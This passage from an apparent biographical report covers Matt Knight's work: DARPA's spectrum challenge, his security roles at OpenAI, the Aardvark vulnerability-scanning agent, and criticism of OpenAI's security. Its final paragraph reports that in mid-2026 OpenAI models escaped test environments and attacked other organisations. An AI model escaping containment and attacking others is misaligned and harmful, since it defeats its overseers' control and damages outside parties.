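2. Relief agencies set up communications after a natural disaster.
3. Crews fight a wildfire, and messages to the air tankers take priority.
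4. Wi-Fi hotspots in a shopping mall cope with surges in demand.
5. The available spectrum shrinks from 20 MHz to 10 and then to 5.

After each round, the two lowest-scoring teams played each other and the loser was eliminated. The remaining five met in the last round, where GatorWings beat MarmotE by one point. GatorWings won $2 million, MarmotE $1 million and Zylinium $750,000. DARPA (2019) named Andersons and Erebus as the other two teams in the top five.

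DARPA's announcement did not rank the other finalists, but Moerman and Seskar write in *AI-Enabled Radios for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* that their own team, SCATTER, came sixth. How Make Radio therefore finished between seventh and tenth. Since one team was eliminated after each round, it was probably out before the fifth round.

Paul Tilghman, who ran SC2 for DARPA, said the competitors fitted 3.5 times as many wireless signals into the spectrum as current methods could, according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. That result comes from an emulator in which every team had a reason to cooperate. Shea concludes in the slides that existing technology can share spectrum this way, but lists efficiency, security and enforcement as unsolved problems.

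### Knight's part in the entry

No known source names Knight as a member of How Make Radio. DARPA's announcements name the company but not the people on its team, and the two biographies that mention Agitator do not mention SC2. He very likely worked on the entry, since he had co-founded the company and specialised in software-defined radio, but it is unknown what he did or how much of the work was his. He was also working at Cruise in 2018, so he may have started on the contest in his spare time.

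The team's radio design is also poorly documented. GatorWings, SCATTER and Zylinium presented papers at a spectrum-sharing conference in November 2019, but the contents list published by IEEE (2019) includes nothing from Agitator or Knight. Zylinium also submitted a final report under an Air Force contract. It is unclear whether Agitator had a similar contract or filed a report.

Robert Baxley, who wrote Zylinium's report with Roy Thompson, may be the Bob Baxley who was Bastille's chief engineer when Knight worked there. If so, Knight's company competed against a former colleague of his.

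## What did he do at OpenAI, and how did his role change?

Knight joined OpenAI in June 2020, when it was a small research lab about to open GPT-3, its newest language model, to outside developers. He gave the month in a podcast interview with the venture capital firm a16z, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code* (2025).

Storyboard18 and TelecomLive's *OpenAI VP Matt Knight resigns* call Knight OpenAI's first security hire, a description that apparently comes from his resignation note. The headline of Goldman (2026), *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, describes Ari Herbert-Voss the same way, but the article itself calls him the "first security research hire" and says he joined in 2019. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, Herbert-Voss sent some hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and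 Jack Clark, then head of policy. Both were worried about misuse of language models and asked him to come and do security research.

Herbert-Voss therefore joined OpenAI first, but as a researcher. Knight was probably the first person hired to protect the company itself, so both descriptions can be correct if Herbert-Voss's includes the word "research".

Knight's responsibilities grew with the company. By August 2024 he led security, IT and privacy, according to Black Hat. CIO News' *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* also lists research. His teams also worked on the Cybersecurity Grant Program, which OpenAI launched in June 2023 with $1 million for outside projects that applied AI to cyber defence.

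### Early attempts to use AI for defence

Knight told a16z that he had arrived with "grand aspirations" of automating security work with GPT-3 but managed to automate nothing. The model could process only a short stretch of text at a time and had too little knowledge of the world. When his team gave it log entries to classify, or code with a bug to find, it failed or made something up.

He changed his mind in the summer of 2022, when the security team tried a version of GPT-4 that was about halfway through training. In one trial, they gave it records of commands people had typed on servers and told it to act as a security analyst, summarise the activity and decide whether a human should review it. When someone was just setting up a web server, the model recommended no escalation and offered tips on making the server safer. When the team made the examples more suspicious, for instance by adding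 a reverse shell (a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine), the model recommended that somebody investigate.

The other trial used more than 60,000 leaked chat messages from a criminal hacking group that had collapsed earlier that year. Knight did not name the group, but the description fits Conti, a ransomware gang. The messages were in Russian, with much slang and shorthand. The team asked GPT-4 whom the group attacked and what defenders should look for. According to the model's answers, the group mostly attacked poorly defended civilian targets, including transport companies, and was getting in through a security appliance. The messages also showed that victims often discovered the intruders and removed them.

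These were informal trials, and Knight was recalling them three years later. He gave no error rates, which matter in reviewing logs because a tool that raises a false alarm on even 1% of ordinary sessions would overwhelm a security team. In practice, his team had the most success using GPT-4 for routine tasks. For example, a Slack bot questioned employees during an investigation and passed their answers to an engineer, who still made the decision.

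OpenAI also began to look for hackers among its users. It worked with Microsoft to identify and remove accounts linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their joint report came out in February 2024, although Knight dated it to early 2023. OpenAI disrupted more than 20 cyber and influence operations between the start of 2024 and that October, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Most were attempts to misuse its models against other people, though heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* describes them as attacks on OpenAI.

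### From head of security to vice president

Knight's title was head of security for his first four years at OpenAI. He still held it in May 2024, when OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and named him a member. The committee's task was to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all of OpenAI's projects (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old one*).

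In a September 2024 post about the departure of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Altman announced that Knight would become chief information security officer (CISO). Business Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reacts as longtime CTO Mira Murati steps down* (2024) listed the appointment among several leadership changes. Altman wrote that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time", in the passage quoted by CIO News, and that the change had been planned for a while.

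About three weeks later, on 15 October, Dane Stuckey announced that he was joining OpenAI from the data analytics company Palantir, where he had been CISO for more than six years. News outlets disagreed about what this meant for Knight:

- Bloomberg's *OpenAI brings on security executive Dane Stuckey from Palantir* (2024) reported that the two men would share the role as co-CISOs. McKay, in *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI*, used the same term.
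- SecurityWeek called Stuckey the CISO and Knight the head of security, and attributed the description of their working relationship to Stuckey.
- heise online reported that Knight would "remain" head of security while Stuckey received the title of CISO.

The accounts conflict only if Knight could not hold both titles. Fordham University describes him as having been "chief information security officer and head of security", and he used both titles in the a16z interview. Bloomberg's version, in which Knight kept the CISO title and shared it with Stuckey, is therefore the most likely one. It is less clear how they divided the work, though according to heise online, Stuckey was to be responsible specifically for the security of AI models and systems.

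Knight moved to security products around the middle of 2025. Fordham's notice for a conference that year lists him as vice president of security products, although it mistakenly gives the moderator, Jason Healey, the same title. By December, Knight described himself as vice president of security products and research. He said he had spent five years in his previous role, which also suggests a move in mid-2025.

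a16z's own page for the episode turns this into five years as CISO. That is true of the work but not of the formal title, which he held for less than a year. Storyboard18 and TelecomLive made a different mistake when he resigned in January 2026, calling him both vice president and CISO. He had given up the second post months earlier, and his interviewer had even congratulated him on "getting rid of" it.

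### How Aardvark worked

Knight's main project in the new job was Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for security flaws in source code and proposes fixes. It began around late 2024 as a research project with Dave Aitel, an application security veteran who was studying uses of language models. They first scanned OpenAI's own code. Developers usually dislike security tickets, but Knight said OpenAI's developers asked for more of Aardvark's findings, partly because it explained each flaw in terms of their own code.

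OpenAI released Aardvark to invited users on 30 October 2025. The agent ran on GPT-5 and connected to a customer's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists Knight and Aitel among eight contributors and describes four stages:

1. **Analysis.** Aardvark reads the whole repository, meaning a project's code and the record of its changes. It then writes a threat model, which sets out what the project needs to protect and how its design does so.
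2. **Commit scanning.** It checks each new commit, or saved change, against the repository and the threat model. When a customer first connects a repository, it also goes through the past commits.
3. **Validation.** It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the test can do no damage.
4. **Patching.** Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a repair. Aardvark scans the repair for new problems and attaches it to the finding for a human to review.

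In an invented example, a website stores private documents, and its threat model records that users must not see each other's files. A developer then adds a download page that accepts any file name. Aardvark might notice that a name beginning with "../" leads out of the user's own folder. In the sandbox, it would use such a name to request another user's file, and receiving the file would confirm the flaw. Codex could then add a check on the file name. The developer still has to approve and install the change, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new agent hunts software bugs like a human* (2025).

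This approach is almost the reverse of the fuzzing Knight had used on radios. A fuzzer works without understanding the code, and a person has to trace each crash to its cause. Aardvark starts from the code, hypothesizes what might go wrong and writes a test for it. In principle, it can therefore find flaws that never cause a crash, such as the one in the example.

### What the test figures mean

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of "golden" test repositories. CyberScoop's *OpenAI releases ‘Aardvark’ security and patching model* noted that OpenAI had not specified which repositories it used. If they were public, the model's training data may have included some of the known flaws.

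The 92% is also a measure of recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the tool's reports that are correct. A tool that finds 92 of 100 flaws scores 92% whether it raises five false alarms or 500. Precision may matter more to a developer who has to read the reports.

Aardvark's results on open-source software are better evidence because outsiders could check them. By the launch, ten of its discoveries had received CVE identifiers, the security industry's reference numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. OpenAI also found in testing that about 1.2% of commits, or code changes, introduce bugs.

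Before Aardvark, the startup XBOW had already built a similar AI system, which had reached the top of the leaderboards for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the bounties did not cover its computing costs. OpenAI's launch figures for Aardvark did not include running costs. RunSybil, Herbert-Voss's company, attacks software that is already running instead of reading its source code.

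OpenAI had prepared for a larger number of discoveries by changing its disclosure policy in September 2025. It no longer committed to strict deadlines for making flaws public, arguing that deadlines put pressure on developers. That helps volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time, but a deadline is often the only thing that makes a slow company fix a flaw.

### The OpenSSH bug

The discovery Knight talked about most was a memory corruption bug that Aardvark found in OpenSSH, the program that administrators worldwide use to log in to servers remotely. This type of bug lets a program overwrite memory it shouldn't change, and in bad cases an attacker can use it to take control of the machine. Specialists have examined OpenSSH for decades, so any new bug of this type is notable.

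Knight said that OpenAI reported the bug, that it received a CVE identifier and that the OpenSSH team fixed it. He did not give the identifier or say how serious the bug was. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, published in March 2026, names OpenSSH among the projects to which the company had reported critical vulnerabilities, but none of the 16 CVE identifiers it lists as examples is for OpenSSH. The bug was probably real, since OpenAI named the project publicly and could easily have been contradicted, but its importance is hard to judge from what OpenAI has published.

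AI tools have since changed how the OpenSSH team publishes fixes. OpenSSH (2026) reported in August that, on several occasions, other researchers had independently found bugs that AI tools had already identified. Attackers could presumably find them too, so the team began to publish fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned release.

Knight had a personal reason to care about open-source software. He told a16z that he owed his career to free tools such as GNU Radio, which he had used in his LoRa research. He often cited the 2024 XZ Utils attack, in which someone gained the trust of the lone volunteer behind a widely used compression library and added a back door to it. An engineer happened to notice the back door before it reached most systems. Knight argued that volunteers have no chance against a foreign intelligence service unless someone gives them better tools, and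 OpenAI offered to scan selected non-commercial projects for free.

### His departure and what followed

Knight announced his resignation on 26 January 2026, less than three months after Aardvark's release. He wrote that with the launch complete, the time felt right to leave, and that he looked forward to exploring new ideas. As of December 2026, he is not publicly known to have announced a new job.

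On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security and made it available to paying ChatGPT customers as a research preview. Users could now correct the threat model, and the agent learned from their feedback about which findings mattered. Over the previous 30 days it had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and reported 792 critical findings (about one per 1,500 commits) and 10,561 high-severity findings (about one per 114).

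OpenAI also reported that the agent's false positive rate had fallen by more than half during the trial period, and that it exaggerated the severity of its findings over 90% less often. Since OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, these figures don't show how reliable the product had become. They suggest that the version Knight launched produced many false or exaggerated findings. Open-source maintainers told OpenAI that they already received too many poor reports and wanted fewer, better ones.

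In June 2026 Clint Gibler, formerly of the code-security company Semgrep, announced in tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security* that he had joined OpenAI to lead its "Cyber efforts". Mike Aiello, who had been CISO of Goldman Sachs and led product for Google Cloud Security, joined with him. Gibler did not mention Knight, and his job may be broader than the one Knight left. It is unclear who was in charge between January and June.

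The work on open-source software has continued. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that extracts patterns from old CVEs and searches other programs for similar flaws. Other AI agents remove doubtful results before engineers check the rest by hand.

### How others judged security in his years

Altman publicly thanked Knight for building a "world-class security team" and for his foundational role at the company. A chief executive's farewell praise is weak evidence of the quality of the work, and other accounts of OpenAI's security in those years are less flattering.

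The best-known breach happened in early 2023. According to The New York Times, which revealed it in July 2024, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, since the hacker had taken no customer data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He later alluded to the incident in an essay, as heise online noted. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

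Reuters published a broader account in November 2026, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

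They complained mainly that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

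OpenAI replied that it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in security. It said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that its main repository did not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so the two sides may be describing partly different periods.

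Reuters's account of these warnings refers to "management" and "top OpenAI leaders" but does not name Knight. He was responsible for security for most of the period, but what part he played is unclear. He may have been among the leaders who heard the complaints, or he may have asked for tighter controls himself and been overruled.

The incidents that drew the most attention to OpenAI's security came after he had left. In mid-2026 its models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that security was inadequate, according to a New York Times article that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved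 a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, one of Reuters' sources said. Two months later the company disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room.
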